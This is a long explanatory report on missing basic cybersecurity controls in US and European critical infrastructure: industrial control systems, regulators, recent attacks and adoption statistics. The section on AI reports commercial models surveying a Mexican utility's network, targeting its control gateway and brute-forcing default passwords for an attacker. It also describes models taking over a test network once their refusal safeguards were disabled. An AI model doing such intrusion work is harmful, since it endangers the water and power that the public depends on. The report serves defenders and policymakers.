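# Why critical infrastructure lacks basic cybersecurity controls, and how governments can require them

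## Industrial control systems, basic security controls and who oversees them

Critical infrastructure means the services whose failure would endanger the public, such as power, water, fuel and key manufacturing. The US government divides it into 16 interdependent sectors. NIST, the federal standards institute, gives an example of this dependence in its 2023 guide to securing industrial systems. If a grid operator loses the microwave link it uses to monitor its transmission lines, a large generator could go offline and a substation could lose power. The resulting blackout can stop refineries, pipelines and water treatment plants even though their own equipment still works.

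Nearly all of these services now run on operational technology (OT), the computers and networks that monitor or control physical equipment. Office computers, or information technology (IT), handle email, billing and records. An IT failure usually means lost data or money, whereas an OT failure can open a valve or stop a motor. Early OT was isolated and used its own hardware and communication protocols. Owners have since replaced much of it with ordinary computers, Ethernet and internet protocols, which cost less and let staff view plant data remotely, but the change also removed most of the isolation.

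### From an operator's screen to a pump

An operator in the control room of a town's water utility sees that a water tower is running low. On her screen, which engineers call a human-machine interface (HMI), she clicks to start a pump. The command travels over the control room's local network to a control server, which keeps track of the remote sites and passes commands to them. The server sends the command to the pumping station over whatever link the utility has there, such as radio, telephone line, fibre or satellite.

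At the station, the command reaches a programmable logic controller (PLC), a small industrial computer that runs pumps, valves or machines. The PLC switches on an output that closes the motor's starter, and the pump turns. Sensors send pressure and flow readings back to the PLC. The control server collects those readings at fixed intervals, such as every 5 or 60 seconds, and the HMI displays them. Engineers call this arrangement, in which one centre supervises scattered sites, SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition).

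Most of the time, the PLC runs the equipment without commands from the operator. The operator enters a target, or set point, such as a water level for the tower, and the PLC holds the level there by reading the sensor, comparing the reading with the target, and starting or stopping the motor. An intruder can therefore do harm by sending a bad command or set point, or by replacing the program that does the comparing, which engineers normally load from a workstation on the same control network. A replaced program can be harder to notice, because it can keep sending normal-looking readings to the control room.

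The PLC itself has little protection against either. Modbus, one of the standard industrial protocols, dates from the 1970s and in its original form carries no proof of who sent a command. In many plants, anyone who can reach the PLC over the network can operate it. SCADA systems have a good deal of redundancy against breakdowns, but NIST warns that this may not be enough against a deliberate attack. A backup pump, for example, will run on the same false command as the main one. Refineries, chemical plants and nuclear sites often have a separate safety system that forces a shutdown when a pressure or temperature passes its limit, but some newer designs let this system communicate with the control system, where older ones kept the two fully apart.

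The system is harder to defend because the operator's screen is only one of several ways in. Managers want production figures, so the office network usually has a link to the control network. In one layout that NIST describes, the office network can reach every control centre. An employee who opens a malicious email attachment may therefore give an intruder a first step towards the HMI.

Equipment makers and maintenance contractors also connect to the utility's control systems from their own premises to diagnose faults. Each account they use is a possible way in for attackers, and the utility does not control the security of the company that holds it.

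Many field sites have a second connection, separate from the control server's link, so that technicians can troubleshoot remotely. NIST describes dial-up modems and wide-area links for this purpose, and operators now often use cellular modems. If the mobile carrier gives the modem a public internet address and there is no firewall in front of it, anyone on the internet can reach the PLC directly, bypassing the control room's defences.

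### The basic controls

The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the federal body that advises infrastructure owners, wrote *Foundations for OT Cybersecurity* (2025) with eight partner agencies. The guide lists five weaknesses that attackers use to get into OT: flawed or outdated software, weak logins, poor separation between networks, unprotected industrial protocols, and insecure remote access. The basic controls are keeping an asset inventory, using multi-factor authentication, segmenting networks, taking systems off the public internet, and removing default passwords. These controls directly address logins, network separation and remote access. They also reduce the number of people who can reach flawed software and old protocols, though they don't fix either.

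An asset inventory is a current list of devices and their software, connections and owners. CISA and its partners recommend recording details such as each device's maker, model, operating system, network address, open ports, user accounts and physical location. They also tell owners to inspect the site in person as well as survey the network. An inventory does not block attacks, but it comes first because a utility cannot disconnect a modem it has forgotten about, or work out whether a newly published flaw affects its equipment. The inventory goes out of date when a contractor installs something without telling anyone.

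An internet-exposed device is one that anyone on the public internet can reach directly. Finding such devices takes little skill. According to CISA's *Primary Mitigations to Reduce Cyber Threats to Operational Technology* (2025), attackers search public address ranges for open ports, using tools available to anyone with a web browser. In July 2026, attackers targeted the exposed PLCs of more than 100 US water systems, TechRadar reported. Taking a device off the public internet stops attackers from reaching it directly, but they could still get in through the office network or a vendor's account. For remote sites that need a connection, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), in *Does the WWS eliminate connections between OT assets and the Internet?* (2024), suggests that water and wastewater systems use multi-factor authentication, firewalls and central logging. These are compensating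 controls, which owners use where they cannot install the standard protection.

Default passwords are the ones a manufacturer sets. They are often simple, they appear in public manuals, and every unit in a product line may have the same one. CISA's *Cross-Sector Cybersecurity Performance Goals* (2025) call for owners to change them before connecting a device to any network. This stops an attacker who has only looked up the password in a manual, but not one who steals the new password or uses a protocol or software flaw that needs no password. Some control equipment has its password written permanently into the software, so the owner cannot change it and must instead use other safeguards, known as compensating controls, and monitor the device's login records.

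Multi-factor authentication (MFA) requires a second proof of identity besides a password, such as a physical security key, a prompt in a phone app or a code in a text message. CISA ranks these methods in roughly that order of strength and accepts text messages only where nothing better is possible. MFA defeats most attacks that rely on a guessed or stolen password, so it is most valuable on remote logins, including those of vendors. PLCs seldom support MFA, so owners of OT systems install it at the gateway through which remote users enter. It therefore doesn't protect connections that bypass the gateway, such as a forgotten modem. It also doesn't help once an attacker controls the laptop of a technician who has already logged in.

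Network segmentation divides a network so that access to one part does not give access to the rest. Engineers group equipment with similar security needs into zones and allow only approved traffic between them. They often add a buffer network, called a demilitarised zone, between the office and the plant. Plant systems place data there for office computers to collect, so no office computer connects to the plant directly. Some owners also install a data diode, hardware that lets data travel in only one direction. Good segmentation can keep ransomware in the billing department from reaching the pumps. It offers little protection against attacks that begin inside a protected zone, for instance from an infected USB stick or through a field modem on the plant side of the firewall. Each exception that staff add to the firewall's rules also weakens it.

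### Who owns the systems

Thousands of separate organisations of very different sizes would have to put these controls in place. The numbers are clearest for electricity. Almost 3,000 utilities distributed power in the United States in 2017, according to EIA's *Investor-owned utilities served 72% of U.S. electricity customers in 2017* (2019), which summarises federal survey data. Enerdata's *Private power utilities supplied over 70% of US electricity consumers in 2017* reports from the same data that only 168 of them were investor-owned, meaning companies with shareholders. Those 168 served 110 million of the country's 154 million customers, an average of nearly 655,000 each.

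Cooperatives, which are nonprofits owned by their customers, numbered 812 and averaged 24,500 customers, according to the trade magazine Transformer Technology. The remaining utilities, a little under 2,000, were public and mostly municipal, and by subtraction they averaged roughly 12,000 customers. So a rule that covered only the investor-owned companies would protect more than 70 percent of customers but leave out about 94 percent of utilities.

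The water sector is far more fragmented. CBS News' *America's water systems are getting hacked amid security gaps* counts 152,000 public water systems, roughly fifty for every electric utility. A system is "public" if it serves the public, whoever owns it, and the count includes schools and campsites with their own wells. Cities and local districts own the systems that supply most households. Private companies own most pipelines and nearly all factories. Factory owners range from global carmakers to workshops with a few dozen employees and no dedicated security staff.

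### Who oversees them

No single agency is responsible for the security of all this equipment. The main bodies are these:

- For the electric grid, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) approves mandatory security standards that the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), a non-profit body, writes and enforces; they cover the high-voltage network and leave out most local distribution.
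- For pipelines, the Transportation Security Administration (TSA), better known for airport screening, issues binding directives to the operators it considers critical.
- For water, the EPA and the states share oversight, which has centred on whether the water is safe to drink.
- For every sector, CISA offers advice, assessments and technical help, but it has no power to make a private owner install a control.

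Most manufacturing has no security regulator. The Congressional Research Service's *Cybersecurity* (2026) compares three sets of rules from agencies within the Department of Homeland Security. The Coast Guard's rule applies to ships, ports and offshore facilities. TSA's proposed rule would apply to about 293 pipeline, rail and bus operators. Only CISA's proposed rule on incident reporting, which would cover some 316,000 organisations in all 16 critical infrastructure sectors, would apply to manufacturers generally. It would require them to report serious attacks but not to take steps to prevent them. CISA missed its October 2025 deadline for the final rule and had still not issued it in June 2026. Some factories have security duties for other reasons, such as a defence contract or a regulated dock, but a typical food or machinery plant can run its control network as it chooses.

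### Mandates, guidance and the wording of rules

A mandate is a legal duty to have a control in place, backed by checks and penalties. Under the Coast Guard's mandate, for example, owners of covered ships and facilities must submit a cybersecurity plan by July 2027 that addresses network segmentation, among other things. The Coast Guard can then inspect them, fine them or refuse a ship entry to port. CISA's performance goals are guidance. CISA describes them as a minimum that every infrastructure owner should meet, but an owner who ignores them breaks no law. After the July 2026 attacks, *What we know so far about the hacking campaign* (Jones, 2026) reported growing calls for minimum standards for water utilities, which would move that sector from guidance towards a mandate.

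Mandates also differ in what they specify. A prescriptive rule names the measure to install, while a performance-based rule names the result to achieve and lets the operator choose the measure. For example, CISA's password goal recommends a minimum length of 16 characters to make passwords harder for attackers to guess or crack. A law requiring 16 characters would be prescriptive, while a law requiring only that passwords be harder to guess or crack would be performance-based.

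The Coast Guard's training requirement is prescriptive. Everyone with access to IT or OT must have cybersecurity training every year, and new staff must have it within 30 days of being hired. TSA's proposed rule is more outcome-based. According to the Congressional Research Service, TSA would set security outcomes and would have to approve higher-risk pipeline and rail operators' programmes for achieving them.

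Each wording has a practical drawback. An inspector can check a 16-character password minimum in a minute, but an old PLC may accept only eight characters, so a strict rule would force its owner to replace the device or break the law. CISA avoids this problem by adding "when technically feasible" and asking for compensating controls where the length is impossible. A performance-based rule allows for the old PLC from the start, but the inspector then has to judge whether the firewall in front of it is good enough, which takes much more time and skill than checking a password's length.

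## Recent attacks through missing basic controls, and what AI changes

In each of the four attacks below, intruders got in through a gap that a basic control would have closed or at least narrowed. The consequences ranged from slogans on a screen to flooding. In the Polish case, it is hard to say which single control would have been enough.

### Colonial Pipeline, 2021

Colonial Pipeline runs a 5,500-mile line that carries about 45 percent of the fuel used on the US East Coast. In spring 2021 the criminal group DarkSide logged in to its network through an old remote-access account that required only a password. The company had stopped using the account but had not closed it. The password was complicated, as the chief executive, Joseph Blount, told a Senate committee that June, so a rule on password strength would not have helped. Investigators later found the password in a batch of leaked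 passwords, but they could not show that the intruders had taken it from there.

On 7 May the group's ransomware locked computers on the office network. Investigators found no sign that the intruders had reached the control network. Colonial's staff stopped the pipeline about an hour after one of them found the ransom note, because they could not tell how far the intruders had got and feared for the control systems. The main lines stayed shut for five days. Drivers panic-bought fuel, thousands of filling stations ran dry, and Colonial paid a ransom of about $4.4 million.

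MFA on that one account would very probably have stopped the attack, since the intruders seem to have had only the password. Segmentation matters here because a company that knows its plant network is cut off from its office network has less reason to stop pumping when ransomware appears in the office. The shutdown led TSA to issue its first binding security directives for pipelines.

### Unitronics controllers, 2023

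In November 2023 a group calling itself CyberAv3ngers began breaking into small PLCs made by Unitronics, an Israeli company. In *Iranian-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit Programmable Logic Controllers Across US Critical Infrastructure* (2026), the FBI, CISA and other agencies tie the group to the cyber command of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. The PLCs were connected directly to the internet, and many still had the factory password. The group took over at least 75 of them in several sectors, including water.

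On many devices, the attackers put a political slogan on the operator's screen. They also replaced the program that ran the equipment with their own, and in 2026 the agencies were still finding that code on devices. The best-known victim was the water authority in Aliquippa, Pennsylvania, which lost the PLC at a station that maintains water pressure for two nearby townships. An alarm went off, staff switched the station to manual operation, and customers kept their water. In County Mayo, Ireland, an attack on the same make of controller left about 180 households on a village scheme without water for two days.

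Either changing the password or taking the PLC off the public internet would have prevented this at little cost. Disconnecting it is safer because it also protects against software flaws that let attackers bypass the password.

### Polish energy sites, December 2025

On 29 December 2025, during freezing weather and snowstorms, attackers struck at least 30 Polish wind and solar farms, two combined heat and power plants, and a manufacturer. They asked for no ransom. CERT Polska, one of the country's national incident response teams, compares the attacks to arson in its *Energy Sector Incident Report*.

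Each farm joins the grid at a substation, where a single device served as both the firewall and the gateway for remote logins. The device was exposed to the internet and required only a password. Some of these devices had also run for long periods with known software flaws. Firms in the industry often reuse the same accounts and passwords across sites, so one stolen login could have given an attacker access to many substations.

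Many of the farms had segmented their networks, but this did not help because the attackers controlled the firewall that separated the segments. With administrator rights on it, they could reach every segment, changing the rules where necessary.

Inside, the attackers found equipment that still had its factory passwords, and they used those to wreck the controllers through which the regional grid companies monitor and operate the wind and solar farms. The companies lost contact with the sites, but the turbines and solar panels kept producing power. CERT Polska thinks the attackers had enough access to interrupt production, though losing all 30 farms would not have destabilized the national grid.

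The operators' computers at the substations give the best evidence on which control mattered. The attackers logged in to the computers that had default passwords and wiped them, but failed to guess the passwords that had been changed, and those computers survived. Changing the default passwords would have saved much of the equipment. MFA at the gateway might have kept the attackers out altogether, but nobody can be sure, because they erased the logs. If they came in through one of the software flaws, a second login step might not have stopped them.

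The larger of the two heat plants serves nearly half a million customers. Late in 2025 intruders entered its office network through remote-access accounts that had no second factor, and there are signs that the same people had been inside since March. On 29 December they launched a program to destroy data across the network. The plant had security software, beyond the basic controls, that watches each computer for suspicious behaviour. It stopped the program on more than 100 machines where it had already started, and the heat stayed on.

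At the smaller plant, which heats the homes of about 50,000 people, the attackers did stop physical equipment. Investigators took more than three months to work out how. CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident*, published in August 2026, explains that the intruders started at a wind farm and went through its cellular router into a private mobile network that the regional grid company used to communicate with its remote sites. The network let any connected device contact any other. One of those devices was a controller at the heat plant that still had its factory password and was also connected to the plant's control systems.

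The intruders spent a week looking around. Then they put the plant's PLCs into stop mode and locked them with a password. A steam turbine and the process water treatment system shut down. Contractors were doing maintenance that day, so staff first took the stoppage for a contractor's mistake. They reset the PLCs and reloaded the programs from backups, and no customer lost heat or power.

Changing the password on that one controller would probably have stopped the attack. The same intruders had twice tried to guess their way into the plant's main firewall and failed. But they did get into the router at the wind farm, even though its factory password had also been changed, and CERT Polska could not establish how.

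In January 2026 CERT Polska matched the servers and routers behind the attack to a group known as Static Tundra or Berserk Bear. The Hacker News (2026) reported that analysts link this group to Centre 16 of the FSB, Russia's security service, and that two security companies, ESET and Dragos, had blamed a different group with moderate confidence. In July, seven months after the attack, the UK and EU member states formally attributed it to Centre 16. The UK government's *UK and EU strike Russian cyber networks with new sanctions* says that 500,000 people could have lost their electricity. CERT Polska's findings support a narrower claim, that nearly half a million customers get their heat from the larger plant.

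### US water systems, July 2026

The July 2026 attacks on American water utilities were technically simpler but affected the public more. The FBI and EPA reported on 30 July, in *Malicious Cyber Actors Targeting Water and Wastewater Sector Internet-Facing Programmable Logic Controllers* (2026), that utilities in at least seven states had been attacked in the previous three days. The attackers reached PLCs over the public internet, changed their network addresses and set new passwords. Operators could no longer see what their equipment was doing, and some could no longer control it. The FBI and EPA describe the attackers as "turning on" passwords, which suggests that some of these devices had never had one.

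Some utilities lost water pressure and some had flooding. Low pressure is a health risk because untreated groundwater can seep into the pipes. CISA (2026) reported the same day that utilities had issued boil-water notices and were running plants by hand for long periods. The severity in each town depended on whether the PLC only monitored equipment or controlled it, the PLC's model, and whether staff could run the plant manually. Minnesota had the largest known cluster, with more than 30 community systems hit, according to the Center for Infrastructure Security in the Era of AI's *Hackers Target Water Systems in at Least Seven States*. Officials there and elsewhere found no evidence that the drinking water had become unsafe.

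In July, attackers targeted more than 100 exposed systems, usually through a programmable logic controller (PLC) wired directly to a cellular modem, according to a CISA advisory quoted in Food Manufacturing's *Water System PLCs Flooded by Cyber Attacks*. That figure counts targets over the whole month, so the number of utilities that lost service is presumably smaller.

Taking the PLCs off the public internet would have stopped these attacks, but some owners did not know they were connected to it. Operators, vendors and contractors had fitted modems that appeared in no records and that routine scans did not cover, and CISA told even utilities with mature security programmes to check their connections again. The FBI and EPA also found that several victims had similar network set-ups supplied by third parties. An attacker who had worked out one customer's system could repeat the attack on the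 others, which helps explain the scale of the attacks.

The two agencies suggested several replacements for an exposed modem, including a private mobile network. Nine days later, CERT Polska reported that attackers had entered the second heat plant through such a network. It advises owners to trust a private mobile network no more than the internet unless they can check its configuration, and to stop the devices on it from contacting one another. Moving a PLC to a private network still hides it from anyone scanning the internet, which would have been enough to prevent the July attacks. But a utility that keeps the factory password remains vulnerable to an attacker who gets onto the private network.

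#### Who attacked the water systems

As of their 30 July notices, US agencies had not said who was responsible for the wave of attacks that began on 27 July. The FBI, CISA and other agencies had attributed an earlier campaign to a group affiliated with Iran. They said the group had been breaking into internet-exposed PLCs at water, energy and local government sites since at least March 2026, probably in response to the hostilities between Iran and the United States and Israel. The earlier campaign was in some ways more dangerous, because the group copied the programs out of PLCs, altered them and falsified what operators saw on their screens. Some of the changes disabled alarms and automatic shutdowns, so equipment could enter an unsafe state without anyone noticing. The agencies last updated their advisory on that campaign on 22 July, five days before the new wave began.

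Journalists and analysts have gone further than the agencies in linking the Minnesota attacks to Iran. CBS News's *A brief timeline of Iranian cyberattacks* reported that investigators were looking into whether Iranian hackers were behind them, and Jones wrote of suspected Iran-linked groups. Musheno's *Mapping Iranian Cyberattacks on U.S. Water Systems* (2026) calls the attacks Iranian outright, based on press reports and analysis by his think tank, CSIS. In November Unit 42, the threat research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, reported that CyberAv3ngers had spent 18 months building tools to tamper with several makes of PLC. According to ThreatRoundup's summary of the research, *CyberAv3ngers Built an 18-Month Toolkit to Rewire US Water PLCs* (2026), the group never needed an unknown software flaw because the PLCs were reachable without one.

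Iranian involvement in the July wave is plausible but not established. The late-July attackers mostly locked owners out, while the earlier campaign altered programs and falsified readings, and the two involved different Rockwell models. But one utility reported altered programs in July, which is some evidence of a link. Who was responsible hardly matters to a utility deciding what to fix, because the same disconnection would have stopped both sets of attacks.

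### What attackers have done with AI

The FBI, EPA and CISA did not mention AI in their July notices, and locking an owner out of an unprotected PLC does not require it. Elsewhere, attackers have begun to use AI. At the Polish manufacturer, CERT Polska thinks a language model wrote a section of the program that destroyed files, partly because the section contains comments that a human programmer would be unlikely to write. The section seems meant to save time by overwriting only part of each file, but it ran more slowly than overwriting the whole file would have.

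AI did far more of the work in an intrusion at the water and drainage utility that serves the Monterrey area of Mexico. Between December 2025 and February 2026, an unknown attacker used two commercial products, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT models, to help break into several Mexican government bodies. Gambit Security, which recovered the attacker's materials, asked Dragos, a firm that specialises in industrial systems, to examine the utility's case. Dragos' *AI in the Breach* describes more than 350 artifacts, most of them malicious scripts written by AI.

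The attacker got into the utility's office network in January and had Claude survey it. They had shown no interest in industrial equipment and had given Claude no background on it. Within hours, Claude flagged one server as a gateway between the office network and the control systems, rated it an important target and began looking for a way through.

The gateway's login page asked for a single password. Claude read the manufacturer's documentation, compiled lists of default passwords and ones connected to the utility, and tried them automatically. None worked, and Dragos found no sign that the attacker got any closer to the control systems. Dragos does not explain why the passwords failed, but most likely the real one was neither a default nor among those the attacker had collected. The defence was still weak because the page had no second factor. If the utility had reused an office network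 password that the attacker already held, the attacker would probably have got into the gateway.

Dragos found no new attack techniques, but the AI sped up the attacker's work and supplied knowledge of industrial systems that the attacker lacked. Tools that used to take days or weeks to build were ready in hours, and the models rewrote them as soon as something failed. This matters for segmentation because an intruder who only wanted government records might once have passed the gateway without recognising it, and a utility can no longer count on that.

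In August 2026, the NSA, CISA and other agencies reported in *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* that unnamed attackers are using AI to write scripts that target a widely used family of Siemens controllers. The attackers disguise the scripts as ordinary monitoring software and find their targets with internet scanning services. Their most frequent targets include the manufacturing, energy, water, chemical and food sectors.

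The agencies think the attackers are so far doing reconnaissance and preparation, testing their scripts against particular PLC models and learning how each site works so that they can disrupt it later. The scripts can change data in a PLC as well as read it, so the attackers could move quickly from preparation to disruption. The agencies write that AI is "dramatically reducing the technical expertise and time required" to build such tools. But the weaknesses on their list are familiar: internet exposure, poor segmentation, published flaws that owners have not patched, and default or missing passwords.

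### What AI can do in tests

AI models' hacking abilities have advanced faster in tests than in real attacks. On 1 December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates advanced models, published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date*. A cyber range is a simulated network built for practice attacks, and this one imitated a company's network. Its builders had hardened it and left no deliberate way in. Both OpenAI models took it over without human help in every run they completed, and did original security research to do so. A typical run with the newer model cost $168. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had never managed it. No model had beaten even the institute's small, weakly defended network until Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview did in April.

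Three conditions made the test easier than a real attack. The institute had switched off the safeguards that normally make the models refuse such work. Nobody was defending the network during the attack. An error in the set-up also gave the models more access at the start than the institute intended.

How reassuring these conditions are depends on the utility. The absence of defenders is a serious gap in the test for a large bank, which has people watching its network at night, but a town water system with no security staff is already in roughly the test's position. A contractor's stolen login is a common equivalent of the extra starting access.

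### Whether the basic controls still work

One view is that AI mainly speeds up attacks on old weaknesses, so the advice on basic controls stays the same and becomes more urgent. Every real case above fits this view. The Monterrey attacker had strong AI help but was stopped by a password that was not on the list. The Siemens scripts depend on exposed or badly protected PLCs. Dragos wrote that it had not seen attackers use AI to disrupt infrastructure on its own, and that the models gave them no new capabilities against industrial equipment.

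But that judgement rests on an intrusion from the winter of 2025–26, and the models in the December test are much stronger. The test is the best evidence for the other view, that AI will also defeat good basic controls. MFA and segmentation both depend on software, in the remote-access gateway and the firewall. An attacker who finds an unknown flaw in either can bypass the control without guessing a password, much as the attackers in Poland bypassed the farms' network segmentation once they controlled the firewall. Finding such flaws used to require scarce experts. A model that does original security research for a few hundred dollars makes it affordable to find them for an attack on a small town.

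Some controls should hold up better against AI than a firewall rule does. A PLC with no route to the internet has no login page for an attacker to reach online, however good their software is, so they must first find another way into the plant. A data diode uses hardware to keep data flowing in only one direction. Many PLCs also have a physical key switch that blocks changes to the program when set to "run", and the FBI and EPA recommend leaving it there. The agencies also tell utilities to practise running their plants by hand. Owners still need an inventory to learn which devices need these protections.

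Dragos also concludes that owners who rely on prevention alone will do worse as AI models improve, and that they need to monitor their plant networks for intruders as well. Dragos sells such monitoring, so it has an interest in this conclusion, but the attack on the larger Polish heat plant supports it, because software that detected the attack under way saved the plant's data. Most small utilities have nobody to read the alerts. I expect their priorities to stay the same, with exposure and default passwords first, because an attacker with a powerful model will still take the easiest route, and at present that route is usually open.

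How long the easy route stays the main danger depends partly on who can get the strongest models. OpenAI and Anthropic can refuse requests, watch for abuse and close accounts, although the Monterrey attacker still got a great deal done on their commercial services. Developers lose these controls over open-weight models, which anyone can download, run privately and strip of safeguards. In October 2026 the research group Epoch AI estimated that these models trail the best closed ones by six to seven months at such work (*Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*). If the gap holds, a freely available model will match GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, around May or June 2027, shortly before the Coast Guard's deadline for ports and ships to submit their security plans.

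## How widely the controls are in place, and how much they prevent

Nobody keeps a register of which utilities and factories have the basic controls. The figures come from inspections of water systems, scans of the public internet and surveys of security staff. Scans cannot detect a badly divided network behind a firewall, and surveys record what staff believe about their plant, which may be wrong. Most of the figures are rough, but they are good enough to show that gaps are common.

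### Water systems

In May 2024 the EPA announced that more than 70 percent of the water systems it had inspected were violating section 2013 of America's Water Infrastructure Act. Section 2013 requires community systems serving more than 3,300 people to assess their risks, write an emergency response plan and certify to the EPA that they have done both. Whether a utility complies therefore doesn't show whether it has good firewalls. Inspectors also found security failures, including default passwords, single logins shared by all staff, and former employees who still had access, but the 70 percent figure doesn't measure how common these were. The inspected systems may also not be typical, because the EPA's regional offices have discretion over enforcement.

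The *Management Implication Report* (2024) from the EPA's internal watchdog, the Office of Inspector General, describes a scan of the public-facing networks of 1,062 drinking water systems. Each system serves at least 50,000 people, and together they serve 193 million. The scan was passive, examining what was visible without trying to break in. On 8 October 2024 it found critical or high-risk weaknesses at 97 systems (9 percent), which supply 26.6 million people. Another 211 had login portals open to the internet, a less serious problem. In total, about 29 percent of these systems had a weakness that an outsider could see and try to exploit.

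This figure could be too high or too low. The scoring covered email security and general IT upkeep as well as exposed equipment, so a neglected mail server could put a utility on the list even if its pumps were well protected. But the scan could not reach systems behind a firewall, and it would probably have missed a forgotten cellular modem, because the modem's address belongs to the phone company. It also covered fewer than 1 percent of the country's public water systems, all of them large. Large systems are the most likely to employ security staff, so the situation is probably worse in small towns.

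*Turning Off the (Information) Flow*, by Censys, a company that maps the public internet, reports that nearly 400 operator screens for US water facilities were online in October 2024, all running the same browser-based software. According to Cybersecurity Dive, only 95 of them, about one in four, required a login, the simplest protection for a screen that is already online. Another 264 let any visitor watch the plant but not control it, and the remaining 40 let any visitor operate it. These figures cover only one vendor's customers, and only those that had put a screen online, so they don't describe the whole sector. The manufacturer's response was lukewarm, but the EPA worked with Censys to secure the screens.

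### Devices on the public internet

Worldwide counts are larger and harder to interpret. Censys (2026) observed an average of 134,000 hosts running industrial control services in early 2026, about 4 percent more than in 2024. A host is roughly one machine reachable at one internet address. Censys' *2026 State of the Internet* (2026) puts more than 40,000 of these hosts in the United States. *2026 Global State of ICS/OT Exposure* (Umbelino, 2026), from the security ratings company Bitsight, found a higher number, around 170,000 exposed addresses a month for most of 2025 in a search for 13 industrial protocols, and about 180,000 after Bitsight added two more.

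Differences in method probably explain part of the gap. Bitsight counts every address it sees in a month, so it may count a device on a mobile network several times as the device's address changes. Both companies also pick up decoys, which researchers put online to attract attackers. Censys removed some hosts from its figures in August 2026 after concluding that they were probably not real industrial devices. WaterISAC, the water sector's body for sharing threat information, considers such counts generally inflated but still urges utilities to find and secure their own screens.

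Other errors push the number down. Bitsight's list leaves out many protocols, and newer controllers also answer on ordinary web and file-transfer services.

Neither company can convert its count into a share of operators, because nobody knows how many industrial devices exist and many of the exposed ones do not belong to critical infrastructure. Two protocols make up about half of Bitsight's total, and one of them, Niagara Fox, is mostly used to manage heating, lighting and similar systems in large commercial buildings. Outsiders often cannot find out who owns a device. About 70 percent of the hosts Censys sees are on consumer and mobile networks, where addresses are registered to the telephone company. A researcher who finds an exposed PLC in a pump house may be able to warn only that company, which has no control over the device.

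Years of official warnings have not brought the total down. The SANS Internet Storm Center (2024), a volunteer-run monitoring service, found that exposure had worsened significantly over the three years to 2024, and it has been roughly flat since. In Europe, however, the Censys count fell from about 47,000 hosts to 43,000 between 2024 and early 2026, and Europe's share of the total fell from 36.5 to 32 percent. The rest of the world added about 9,000 hosts over the same period. France, Italy and Belgium account for most of Europe's decline.

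Censys suggests that NIS2, the EU's security law for essential services, may have helped, but says its data cannot establish the cause. Umbelino's figures support that caution. In Belgium, exposure of the Modbus protocol fell by 42 percent during 2025, a pattern he thinks fits a targeted clean-up. In Portugal, which is subject to the same directive, exposure rose by 86 percent. The directive alone does not explain these opposite results, but differences in how quickly or seriously each country applied it might.

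### MFA and remote access

Scans can't show whether a utility's vendors use a second login step, so the figures for MFA come from surveys. The SANS Institute, a security training company, runs the most regular one. The 2025 edition, *State of ICS/OT Security 2025* (Christopher, 2025), asked 330 professionals how fully they had applied nine controls on remote access to industrial systems. No control, including MFA, was fully in place at more than 33 percent of the organisations. Many others had applied controls to some of their remote access points. Christopher considers adoption of MFA, segmentation for remote users and limits on vendor access fairly high, and much higher at sites where the law requires secure remote access.

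Stricter controls are rarer. Only 23 percent fully require remote users to pass through a jump host, a monitored intermediate computer between the user and the plant. About 13 percent record sessions everywhere, and 8 percent fully require someone to approve each session as it starts, according to a later SANS Institute article on the same data. The article also reports a more basic problem, which is that 31 percent had no formal inventory of their remote access points, so any of them that reported MFA on every access point could only be counting the ones they knew about.

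The respondents chose to take part, and nearly everyone who answers a SANS survey works for an organization that employs someone to handle industrial security. A town water system with two operators and no IT department is unlikely to be included. Adoption is therefore probably lower across all utilities than among the respondents.

Survey answers also depend on who in the organisation gives them. *CISOs say OT will survive a cyberattack* (Zorz, 2026) reports that every security chief who answered in the 2026 survey expected the plant to keep running if attackers took over the whole office network. Among the 696 practitioners in the main survey, 15 percent said their critical processes could run safely by hand for more than 48 hours, and 40 percent did not know. The group of chiefs was small, but the difference in their answers is a reason to give less weight to surveys that question only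 executives.

Evidence on manufacturers comes almost entirely from surveys, because most factories have no security regulator and so no inspection results. The headline SANS figures combine all industries. More than half of the 2025 respondents had at least one site under mandatory security rules, and those sites reported more remote access controls. A typical factory without such rules is therefore likely to fall below the survey average.

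### Segmentation

Kovacs (2026), in *Only 13% of OT Network Segments Are Fully Isolated*, reports on a September 2026 analysis by Forescout, which sells network security products. Forescout also found that industrial and medical devices often share a segment with other business equipment. Full isolation is a demanding standard, which a segment would presumably fail if it contained a single misplaced office printer. The figure also counts segments rather than operators, so it does not show what share of operators have segmented their networks. A plant could keep its most dangerous equipment well apart and still have several mixed segments elsewhere.

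Many office networks are not fully segmented either, which makes the plant figure less surprising. Cisco's *The Segmentation Report 2026* (2026) cites a 2025 survey in which 79 percent of security professionals called segmentation a top priority, but only 33 percent had fully implemented it both between large zones and between individual machines. Cisco sells segmentation products, and it set a strict standard by requiring both.

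Dragos sells monitoring to industrial plants and responds to break-ins at them. The SANS Institute's summary of its 2026 annual report lists weak segmentation, overexposed systems and poor visibility among the faults that remain widespread. In August, Dragos' *xOT-Native Network Visibility and Security Monitoring* (2026) concluded that most organisations lack the visibility to detect groups already positioning themselves inside industrial environments. Dragos knows plants mainly through its own products and casework. Its findings may overstate the problem, because companies that have called in an incident responder may be in worse shape than average, or understate it, because companies that can afford specialist monitoring may be in better shape.

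### Inventories

The US government's attempt to inventory its own equipment gives some idea of how hard the job is. A 2020 law set security requirements for connected devices at 23 civilian agencies. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, checked their progress in *Internet of Things* (2024). FedScoop reported that three agencies expected to miss the 30 September deadline for their inventories and six gave no time frame, while the Small Business Administration said it had no such devices. By GAO's 2026 count, 7 of 22 civilian agencies had fully inventoried their operational technology and connected devices.

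That is 32 percent, and two surveys give similar figures. MeriTalk reports that 36 percent of 100 federal officials responsible for OT security said they had full visibility of their assets. *Even with OT network visibility, critical infrastructure operators struggle with legacy equipment* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a survey in which 68 percent of critical infrastructure leaders could not see every connected asset, so at most 32 percent could. The agreement is partly luck, because the questions differ, but about a third is still a reasonable working estimate of the share of large organisations with complete inventories.

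GAO's figure is the most reliable of the three because auditors checked it, but federal agencies are a poor proxy for utilities. They have a legal duty, central guidance and IT departments, all of which many utilities lack. A small water system also has far fewer devices to list. One person could visit the sites and list them in a few days if assigned the work.

### What has changed since 2022

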